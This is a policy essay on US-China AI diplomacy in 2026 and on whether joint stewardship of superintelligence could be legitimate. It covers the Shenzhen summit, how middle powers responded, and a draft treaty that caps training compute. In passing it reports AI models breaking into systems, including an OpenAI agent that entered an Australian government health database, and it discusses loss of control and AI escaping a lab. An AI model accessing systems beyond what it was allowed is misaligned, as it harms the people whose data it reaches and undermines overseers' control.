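Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither government has published a list of these guardrails. The declaration the two leaders issued with Putin the same day did not cover AI.

The next day Bessent told CNBC about another understanding, which he considered very important. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described it in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that neither side should launch a major operation without human involvement.

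These are different rules. If the limit applies only to major operations, a drone could choose its own targets once a general had ordered the attack. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the two governments used about nuclear weapons in 2024. An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved but arguably not in control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

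The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the guardrails nor the military understanding. It says that Xi called on both countries to guard against the security risks of AI and make sure that it "always remains under human control", and that Trump wanted more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Governments leave a great deal out of these summaries, so the omission does not prove that Xi refused anything. But a promise that only the American side has described is weaker than the Lima one, which both sides published.

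| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which both presidents supposedly agreed to use | "AI", except when reporting Trump's words |
| Regular dialogue | Agreed in Washington | Agreed in Beijing, set up in Washington |
| Incident channel | Agreed, without a definition of an incident | The same |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Not in the summary of the Shenzhen meeting |
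| AI under human control | "Human judgment firmly in command", in Bessent's speech before Shenzhen | Xi's own request in Washington and Shenzhen |

### The "responsibilities of leadership"

Bessent came closest to setting out a theory of the American position in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said that as AI advanced, the two countries would have to manage new kinds of risk and show how they could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

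Loke's questions about responsibility (by whom, to whom, for what, and why) show how much Bessent was claiming. He said that two nations are responsible for managing risk because they lead, but he did not say to whom they are responsible. The phrase "responsibilities of leadership" could mean leading the world or just being ahead in a technology, which does not in itself give a country authority over others.

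In May, Guo had at least named a beneficiary, the international community. The term is close to Truman's "mankind" and has the same weakness. Unlike Truman, Guo did not claim that anyone should withhold the technology from others for their own good.

Bessent's language also contrasts with his other statements, which stress competition with China. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September, two weeks before the Washington summit, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A government can believe this and still want a hotline. But a government that puts winning above everything else will be reluctant to accept a limit that slows it down, and self-restraint is one of the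 qualities other states look for in a custodian.

Trump has mostly declined to accept such limits. In September he said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", with the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His administration has also rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally, as Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025.

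The case for this is reasonable. Badly written rules could slow American companies without slowing Chinese ones, and the administration does review some models before release, though in private. But the United States is then defining its own responsibility, and can change it without telling anyone.

### China's offer to everyone else

China has called for more rules on AI and for more states to help write them. In October 2023 Xi presented a Global AI Governance Initiative, which states that all countries, whatever their size or strength, have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development and supports talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, perhaps with its headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai,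 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, according to Asia Times (2026).

Taken literally, these proposals rule out a duopoly, because if every country has an equal right to develop AI, two of them cannot have a right to stop the rest. China took much the same position on nuclear weapons in 1963, though it later defended the nuclear hierarchy. The proposals also serve China's interests. Equal access is an attractive principle for a country that the United States is trying to cut off from advanced chips, and China would have some influence over any rules written by a body based in Shanghai.

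They also require little of China's own laboratories. In Washington in September, and again in Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts his measured tone in Washington with Trump's dismissal of the danger. Between the two meetings, Moonshot gave up control of Kimi K3.1 Pro by publishing its weights. Perhaps Xi meant only that a person should always be in charge of each system. Open-weight models can meet that requirement, but it would not prevent the person in charge from being a criminal.

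China does enjoy being one of the two top AI powers. Guo's phrase "leading AI powers" ranks both countries above the rest, which is flattering to both. But if China openly claimed to control AI jointly with the United States, it would have to explain itself to the developing countries it has promised equal rights.

### Risk reduction is not joint custody

Neither the United States nor China has claimed that the two of them have an exclusive right to advanced AI. Both have it, and American officials in particular often say that nobody else comes close, but neither government has said that others must stay behind or asked them to promise not to build any kind of AI. The two have not offered to write the world's rules for AI together, and they disagree about whether there should be many.

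The agreements between the United States and China on AI are more like the one the American and Soviet navies made in 1972 than the American and Soviet draft of the NPT in 1967. After years of dangerous manoeuvres at sea, each navy promised to keep its ships at a safe distance from the other's and not to stage mock attacks on them. This made war less likely, which benefited everyone, but it gave the two navies no authority over other countries' ships. Rivals can reduce the risk between them in this way without anyone else's consent because they are limiting only themselves. The NPT draft, by contrast, placed duties on states that had not written it.

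Bessent's protocol on non-state actors is the part most likely to turn into something like the NPT. Few governments seem likely to oppose keeping the strongest models from terrorists, but a serious protocol would have to stop companies such as Moonshot from publishing the weights of their strongest models, and a hospital in Brazil would then lose access to them too. The two governments would be deciding which models everybody else could have, whether or not they claimed a right to do so.

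The incident channel is also open only to the United States and China, so China could hear of an American accident before Canada did. Yet an AI system that escapes from a laboratory can attack computers anywhere. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states agreed on a convention that requires a country to warn others, directly or through the IAEA, if a nuclear accident could send radiation across their borders. A custodian that felt responsible to the world would want a similar agreement for AI.

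The United States claims a right to deny advanced AI to others, but it claims this right alone and uses it mainly against China. On the Monday before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new limits to strain relations. In September three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

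Hostility by itself would not prevent a joint claim, since the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the NPT during the Cold War. But by 1967 the Soviet Union had had nuclear weapons for 18 years, and the United States was no longer trying to stop it from getting them. In 2026 the United States is still trying to keep China from getting the chips it needs to build the most advanced AI.

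## How have other states responded to American and Chinese dominance of AI?

In *The AI Divide*, a Foreign Affairs article, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) estimate that the United States and China employ 70 per cent of the world's top machine learning researchers and control 90 per cent of its computing power. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025 and China about 15 per cent, so a country that needs to rent computing power faces mostly American dominance. Top researchers are split much more evenly, with about 37 per cent working for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

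Most other countries buy their AI from foreign companies. Winter-Levy and Leicht point out that nobody can stockpile this access like oil, because every question to a frontier model has to reach a working data centre that somebody else controls. They warned in February that Washington could cut off access. In June the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic cut foreign users off from the company's two newest models for more than two weeks.

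"Middle powers" such as France, India and Britain have capable governments and large economies but can't build frontier AI on their own. These states and many poorer ones have tried to get the United States and China to agree, taken the matter to the United Nations, joined forces, and either built their own AI or moved closer to one of the two leading countries. Most have tried several of these at once.

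### Getting the two leaders to talk

Britain invited China to the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and both China and the United States signed the summit's declaration. In April 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from both countries to agree on priorities for safety research. Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped to organise the meeting, explained that Singapore wants the countries that will build the most advanced AI to talk to each other, because it knows it will not build such AI itself and will have to live with what others build.

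Urging the United States and China to agree is a modest aim and probably a realistic one. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported a week before the Washington summit that hopes for any global approach rested on these two governments. But urging an agreement gives other states no say in its terms.

The new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 how Britain would "deliver leadership in a changing world" (Burnham, 2026, *PM speech at UNGA*). Carter (2026), in *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US*, writes that he presented Britain as a possible bridge between countries. In the same speech he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). China may not see an American defence partner as a neutral go-between.

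### A forum for everyone

Most countries had no part in the early rules on AI. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 UN finding that 118 countries belonged to none of the major governance initiatives and only seven, all developed countries, belonged to all of them.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which all member states could take part in or draw on. The resolution passed by consensus, partly because it limited both bodies to non-military AI and barred the panel from prescribing policies.

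The consensus broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. China, Russia and many of America's allies voted in favour. A government risks little by supporting a scientific panel, so the vote is weak evidence that these allies would defy Washington when they had more to lose. But it does show that they rejected the American argument that the UN was exceeding its authority.

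The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with nearly 170 states attending. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said there that AI was too consequential for a few to shape, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). But governments did not agree on much. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, compares the statements that governments submitted. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law.

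Governments repeatedly called for universal access to AI and the skills to govern it. They said very little about where states should deal with AI that threatens peace. Many evidently want more AI sooner, so their main demand would conflict with a plan by the United States and China to withhold the strongest models.

Brazil has made a similar demand through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. At the group's summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, members issued a separate statement on AI that called for the United Nations to be at the centre of its governance, and President Lula said that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. China belongs to BRICS and issues joint statements with the Group of 77, so neither group represents only countries outside the two leading powers, and the positions of both are easier to use against American dominance than against Chinese dominance.

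### France and the Security Council

By September 2026, AI had become a general concern. National leaders or their delegates raised it in 128 of 194 statements to the General Assembly, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

On 23 September France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wrote in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) that he had called in the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face because of that summer's break-ins by AI models. He thought it would be naive to assume that governments knew about every incident. He described the meeting as the first step in an international effort at regulation that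 would take time but was "irreversible".

The meeting gave him little reason for such confidence. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Barrot asked for common rules and a global governance mechanism within the UN, and Britain's foreign secretary wanted safe models and transparent companies. Michael Kratsios replied for the United States that rapid progress was no reason to pause. He warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls.

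France could call the meeting because it held the Council's presidency, which rotates monthly among all fifteen members, not because it has a permanent seat. South Korea, an elected member, had used the presidency a year earlier to hold an open debate on AI. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, reports that South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, said it was time "to explore new governance structures". So many states wanted to speak that the debate resumed twice, as recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). France's permanent seat does give it a veto, but the United States and China have one too, so the Council cannot bind either of them against its will.

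### Middle powers together

At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that Canada was cooperating with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers". (Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres.) The following month, 85 countries attended a summit in Spain on military uses of AI. Only 35 endorsed its declaration, including Canada, France, Germany, Britain and South Korea, but not the United States or China. A training page from the Royal Australian Air Force says that the two powers' weaker engagement leaves middle powers with a strategic choice about their role in shaping the rules.

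Other states can write military AI rules for themselves, which may be worth doing because their own forces use AI. But rules that leave out the United States and China do little to protect anyone from those two countries.

A supply-chain coalition might have more influence. Siyi Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that making everything at home is hopeless, and that small groups of countries should combine the parts they are good at. Her example is the supply chain for optical components in advanced chips, where French, Israeli, American and Swedish firms each specialise in a different stage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise argues that no middle power can match the leaders alone, but that middle powers together can keep some choice over technology.

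So far, pooling resources among middle powers has been advocated more than practised. Chatham House, the British think tank, finds few middle powers forming alliances to gain leverage over the United States and China. This is because the countries with the most to contribute compete for the same investment, and several of them rely on the United States for their defence. An American offer to one of them can therefore be worth more than a promise from all the others.

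### Building at home or choosing a partner

France has tried hardest to build its own frontier AI, through the company Mistral. Winter-Levy and Leicht think France has too little energy, computing power and talent for its ambitions. The Dutch firm ASML, which makes chip machinery, became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025. The European Union announced plans that year to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for a few very large computing centres, though these would still need mostly American chips. Wang's *In the age of AI sovereignty anxiety* cites a Chinese academic who called European technological sovereignty an "illusion" and urged Beijing to make Chinese products indispensable to middle powers. The academic was giving advice on how to sell to Europe, so this view is hardly neutral, but Chatham House also concludes that no middle power can match American and Chinese spending.

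India has kept more options open. Its government subsidises chips for local developers, and in February 2026 it hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi. During the summit it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative that offers allies technology in return for help with the semiconductor supply chain. India once refused to join the nuclear order on unequal terms, but it is trying to improve its terms in the AI order from within, perhaps because there is no AI treaty to refuse and there is a lot of technology it wants to buy.

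Malaysia courts investment from both the United States and China, as does much of Southeast Asia. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) reports that both countries increasingly seek partners in the region. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) calls countries that move between the leading models of AI governance "swing states". Hass (2025), a former American official, advises Southeast Asian governments to keep this balance because appearing aligned with only one power would be dangerous and limiting. The strategy works as long as each power lets its partners use the other's technology. The United Arab Emirates has instead aligned itself with Washington, becoming the first foreign partner in OpenAI's Stargate data centre project.

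African governments have less to offer investors. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024 that concentrates on development, skills and African data, and a meeting in Kigali the next year proposed a $60 billion fund. Meanwhile, many developers download Chinese models. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* gives the example of AfriqueQwen-14B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen that researchers in Montreal trained further on 20 African languages. Nobody can switch off a model that a university already has on its own computers, but the university depends on Chinese companies for the next version. An agreement between the United States and China not to publish the weights of powerful models would close this route.

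Leicht and Ball (2026) think middle powers should worry less about building frontier models and compete on using them in government and business (*The Race Worth Winning*). This is sensible economic advice, since most of the benefits come from use, but the more these countries rely on foreign models, the more they would lose if they were cut off. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that countries such as Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia could gradually lose control of their own policies as their governments come to depend on foreign systems.

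### Does testing American models give Britain influence?

Britain has moved closest to the United States. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which France and India chaired. Winter-Levy and Leicht call the British strategy bandwagoning. They also report that the United States suspended a technology deal with Britain in December 2025 in a dispute over British food safety standards, so siding with the United States did not protect Britain from pressure on an unrelated matter.

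Britain has expertise in testing AI models that American companies want. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has some of the most experienced testers outside the companies and examines leading American models, often before their release. OpenAI said in 2025 that the institute had found weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse, some of which OpenAI had fixed. Few other governments have changed an American model so directly.

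This influence extends only to the details of the product. The institute has depended on companies' cooperation and cannot stop a release in California. It also depends on the American government. An order like the one in June would cut off British officials' access along with everyone else's unless it exempted allied governments. Britain's nuclear force is similarly dependent, since it fires missiles that the United States maintains.

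Expertise still gives Britain some bargaining power, because a company that shut the institute out would lose free testing and an independent opinion that customers trust. Burnham also wants to promote global AI rules through the G20, whose presidency Britain holds in 2027. This will be a harder test of British influence because, as Stan notes, Trump rejects such rules. If access to Washington gives Britain a say in American policy, and not only in how companies patch their models, that influence should show in the G20 effort.

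### Reactions to the summits of 2026

On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Bessent had proposed an incident channel to China three days earlier. The channel would include neither Australia nor France, although Barrot describes Hugging Face as a Franco-American platform. The Center on International Cooperation calls the resulting agreement narrow and suggests that it and the UN's efforts might eventually converge.

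The sharpest comments about AI at the summits have come from people who do not speak for governments. After the Washington summit, García Herrero concluded in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) that neither leader meant to slow down and that the rest of the world "is not part of the conversation". Gideon Rachman called the Shenzhen summit "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling" in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), which warns that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make smaller countries more dependent. The German chancellor compared the Shenzhen summit to Yalta, but he was talking about Ukraine.

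A government that has not commented publicly on the AI channel may welcome it, may be waiting to find out what it covers, or may not want to annoy a supplier. Silence for any of these reasons is not consent, because the two leaders did not ask other states to sign, ratify or endorse anything.

### What they can withhold

When states considered the NPT in the 1960s, they could bargain by withholding their signatures. The superpowers wanted nearly every state to join, especially those that could build a bomb, such as West Germany and Sweden. Mexico and others used the superpowers' need for support to change the treaty's text. There is no comparable AI treaty for other states to shape today, but some of them control things that the United States and China need.

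Chip manufacturing offers the clearest examples of other states' leverage. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips and that ASML has an effective monopoly on the machines needed to make them. Chatham House lists cheap energy and skill at regulation as other possible sources of standing. Minerals give most countries less leverage, because China mines about 70 per cent of rare earths and processes 90 per cent, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*. China used its position successfully in 2025, when it eased its restrictions on rare earths as part of a deal in which the United States let Nvidia sell it a previously restricted chip.

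| What a state could withhold | Main holders outside the two leaders | Main obstacle to using it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip machinery | The Netherlands | ASML needs American components, and the Dutch rely on NATO |
| Advanced chips | Taiwan | Taiwan needs American help against China |
| Purified silicon | Germany and South Korea | China could develop its own supply |
| Rare earths | Few states have much | China does most of the processing |
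| Customers | The European Union, India, Brazil | Their own firms would lose the best models |
| Energy and data centre sites | The Gulf states, Malaysia | Other hosts compete for the same projects |
| A promise not to build dangerous AI | Any state able to train it | Neither leader has asked for one |

The Dutch government already withholds ASML's most advanced machines from China, largely at the request of the United States. Control over these machines is the strongest leverage any middle power has, and it has mostly been used to help the United States against China. Using it against the United States would be far harder, for the reasons in the table.

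A country can also lose its leverage by using it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, and Siyi Liu notes that South Korea responded by developing its own producers. Winter-Levy and Leicht similarly note that a country can sell its data only once. ASML's position is stronger because chipmakers continually need its machines and expertise.

Data centre sites may become more valuable. García Herrero reports that local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A country with spare electricity and little local opposition can ask for something in return for hosting a centre, such as guaranteed access to the models that run there. Once the centre is built, the host could cut off its power, and the American company could withhold updates, without which the models would soon fall behind. The host would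 still have more bargaining power than most non-nuclear-weapon states had in 1968.

Promising not to build dangerous systems gives these states little bargaining power at present, because hardly any of them could train a frontier model. That could change quickly if the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling about sixfold a year. A state that made the promise now would get little in return, as some non-nuclear-weapon states felt they had by 1995, when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. A state that waited might get more, but by then more states would be able to build the dangerous systems, including some that would refuse to promise anything.

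## Could joint United States–China stewardship of superintelligence be legitimate?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would ask other states to promise not to build superintelligence. Neither government has made such a request. The draft is the most developed plan for two-power control of the technology, and its fifteen articles are specific enough to show what the two governments would give up, what they would gain, and what they could do to everyone else.

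Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so they would limit the number of calculations instead:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | Allowed without approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve in writing |
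| More than 10^24 | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in two years. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The upper limit is low, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as much computation. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits useless within a few years.

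### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would set policy, appoint the head of the technical body that does the daily work, and decide when to send inspectors to a suspicious site. The Council could act only if all its members agreed, and any member could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states to bargain for seats. States without seats could join the Council's discussions only by invitation.

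The two founders would accept a good deal of intrusion from each other. An American company would need the signature of a Chinese inspector in its data centre to carry out a medium-sized training run. The NPT requires nothing similar of the nuclear-weapon states.

The founders would be much better protected from everyone else. The Council must agree unanimously to send inspectors to a suspicious site, so each founder could block a visit to its own territory. The Council would also rule on complaints about its own members. It could amend the agreement without the consent of the other parties, who could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years. An amendment to the NPT, by contrast, needs the support of a majority of the parties and binds only the states that ratify it.

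*Article IX* of an earlier treaty text on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, would have placed auditors from an international agency inside high-risk organisations. In the November draft, the United States and China supply the auditors. The audits might be just as good, but a German laboratory would have to admit auditors from two foreign governments instead of from an agency to which Germany belonged.

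### Joining, refusing and leaving

Scher and colleagues think nearly all states would join, partly because of the founders' influence and partly because members could own AI chips and keep using existing models under supervision. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but they would need the Council's unanimous approval to buy chipmaking equipment. States outside the agreement would normally get neither.

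If an outsider seemed to be building superintelligence anyway, any party could take "Protective Actions" against it, including sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, the party taking action would first have to try milder measures such as sanctions. It would also have to publish its reasons and could not use the danger as a pretext for conquest or regime change. The Council would review the action, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

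Scher and colleagues justify this by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one on any ordinary reading. Their precedents, which include the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, show that states take such action but not that they are entitled to. The draft's claim to legitimate authority is weakest here, because it imposes a duty by force on states that never accepted that duty.

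A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making machinery, and it would remain open to attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. These terms are sensible if one withdrawal could endanger everybody, but they would also make it very hard for a state to take back its consent.

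In the paper's illustration of how governments might get there, the United States and China would exchange information, set up secure channels and test inspection methods before most other countries took on commitments. The dialogue and incident channel of 2026 look a little like the beginning of this process. Other states would be at a disadvantage because they would join late. Mexico could improve the NPT because the superpowers still needed its support when they showed it their draft.

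### Slowing down, or sharing the result

The two countries could also reduce the danger without a ban. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country racing for superintelligence may lose the race, provoke a war with a rival that fears being overtaken, or lose control of the AI. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, but losing control of the AI would harm even the country that won.

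Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing now, and they blame mostly Americans, especially those in the technology industry, for the idea that it is. Their evidence is what China says and does in public, so it cannot rule out a secret programme. But if they are right, the United States could avoid much of the danger by not provoking a race.

They also expect better algorithms to undermine any ban eventually. They put more hope in joint research on safety, and in each country sharing what it learns, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing such knowledge requires no authority over anyone, but it would not be enough if somebody built superintelligence before researchers knew how to control it.

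*AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would slow AI development without stopping it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it recommends a deal among all major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with companies in several countries advancing slowly. Rodriguez and Cox explain in their introduction to an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, that superintelligence would arrive in 2040 under the plan, after a cautious decade of work on controlling it and spreading its power widely. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the proposal's text, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's "linchpin". Such a regime would have to decide who may build and how fast. It would therefore have more to allocate than the managers of a ban, and other states would have more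 reason to want a say in it.

The two governments could also agree to share power before either knows which of them will lead. Suppose China has a one-in-four chance of building superintelligence first, the United States has the other three, and the winner takes all the world's power and resources. Suppose each government values a share x of these at √x, so that the first tenth matters more to it than the last. Racing is then worth 0.25 × √1 = 0.25 to China, the same as a guaranteed share of 0.25², or about 6 per cent. It is worth 0.75 to the United States, the same as a guaranteed share of about 56 per cent. Both governments would therefore do better than racing under any deal that guarantees China between about 6 and 44 per cent and the United States the rest.

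The square root is only an illustration, but any government that prefers a guaranteed share to a gamble on getting everything will find some such deal attractive. The governments have to agree before either knows it has won, because the winner would then have no selfish reason to share. Even then, someone has to enforce the deal, and a winner with superintelligence may be too strong for that.

In this example, too, the two countries' shares add up to 100 per cent. Brazil gets nothing because it had almost no chance of winning and so nothing to trade. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a stricter test of fairness, in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Someone in that position would have about a four-in-five chance of being neither American nor Chinese, and would be unlikely to agree to divide the world between those two countries.

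### The case for two custodians

Two governments can agree more easily than 191, as the last three NPT review conferences showed. Inspection is easier too. Scher and Thiergart point out that if only a few countries hold the chips, inspectors need fewer governments to cooperate.

Two governments can also act faster than many. Nearly seven years passed between the Irish resolution of 1961 and the signing of the NPT. In the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could tighten a training limit at once, and a government accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, this speed might matter more than any other feature of the arrangement.

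No halt could work without the United States and China, which have most of the world's computing power. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, whereas if both paused, the next developer might need a couple of years. But the two countries do not control the supply of chips. Taiwan makes most of the best ones, and Scher and colleagues hope it would declare itself bound by the rules, as it has with the NPT. It would then be following an agreement in which it had no vote. This shows that any arrangement has to include the United States and China, but not that they should run it alone.

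The most persuasive argument is that the United States and China would be protecting themselves. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft holds that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. If so, Washington and Beijing have the same interest in preventing its development as everyone else, and would act on it even if they cared nothing for other countries. A realist can therefore accept the argument.

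But this works only while nobody can control superintelligence. Once a government believed it could, it would stand to gain enormously from building the technology, and other countries would have reason to fear it. The two founders could then agree between themselves to lift the ban.

### The case against

The United States and China together have about 1.75 billion people, roughly a fifth of humanity. The other four-fifths would bear the risk of any mistake but have no vote on the Council. Even a fifth overstates the share of people represented, since Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out.

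A defender could rightly say that people benefit from limits on AI development whether or not they helped to design them, but the Council would also decide how long those limits last. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up beneficial AI and might last for decades. A country where many people die of diseases that better AI might cure could reasonably accept more risk for faster progress, while another might want to wait longer than the founders do. Engineers who can estimate the risk still cannot settle for other people how much of it is worth taking.

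Temporary control may also become permanent, because the agreement has no end date. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, but they leave the details open and let the Council decide. They answer the fear of authoritarian rule by arguing that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence that obeyed its makers. This is a serious argument against the race, but it is not an argument against a ban governed by more countries.

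Each government also doubts the other's fitness to be a steward, and an outsider could agree with both. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the United States should stay ahead partly because superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last. Rendall and colleagues grant that this fear is reasonable, but answer that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. Mutual suspicion has one advantage, since neither government would take the other's word about its data centres, but it would not protect a third country if both governments wanted the same thing from that country.

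### Three designs

Joint stewardship could mean an exclusive right for the two states to build superintelligence, a ban that binds them and that they enforce, or a fixed-term mandate from a wider body to enforce a ban. The table applies the six conditions for a stewardship claim to each design.

| Condition | Exclusive right to build | Ban the two enforce | Delegated mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Fails for now: neither can show that it could control what it built | Mostly met: they hold most of the chips, but inspection methods are immature | The same, if they still do the work |
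| Consent | Fails: others would only be told | Weak: states could sign, but refusing would be very costly | Good, if states that could safely refuse vote for it |
| Fair exchange | Weak: others would get promises of later benefits that they could not enforce | Partial: safety and access to chips, but no guaranteed amount | Good, if renewal depends on delivery |
| Self-restraint | Fails: they would build what they forbid to others | Good, until both want to relax the ban | Good: they could not relax the ban alone |
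| Accountability | Each answers only to the other | Each inspects the other, and the rest can only complain | Good on paper: they report and must seek renewal |
| Effectiveness | Doubtful: it removes rivals but leaves a race between two | Plausible, if neither cheats or leaves | Plausible, but slower, and a vote could fail at a bad moment |

If the United States and China had an exclusive right to build superintelligence, they would have to control it, which nobody knows how to do. If they instead enforced a ban, they would have to count chips and catch cheats, which is difficult but resembles work that inspectors already do. If builders prove that they can control superintelligence, the judgement about the two states' capacity to exercise an exclusive right would change, but the judgements about consent and restraint would not.

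The ban does well on self-restraint because its founders have the most to give up. American companies have invested enormous sums in advanced AI, while Luxembourg loses little by promising not to build superintelligence. The ban's weakness is that the two founding governments can drop it by agreement between themselves. It would be more reassuring if they needed permission from others.

It would be hard to tell whether states had freely consented to the ban. South Korea ratified the NPT partly to get a reactor. A state that faced losing its AI chips, and possibly being attacked, if it refused the ban would have much less choice, so a long list of signatures would be weak evidence of free consent. Support from countries that could have built their own systems, or that make things the United States and China need, would be stronger evidence.

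The delegated mandate looks best in the table partly because nobody has tried it for AI. A body that gives a mandate needs some means of taking it back, as the League of Nations' similar system for territory shows. After the First World War, the League handed former German and Ottoman lands to the victors to govern as "a sacred trust of civilisation", a phrase Truman later borrowed for the atomic bomb. The governing powers sent yearly reports to a commission in Geneva. Britain's mandate over Iraq ended in 1932, but South Africa refused to leave South West Africa after the UN General Assembly ended its mandate in 1966. The territory became independent, as Namibia, only in 1990.

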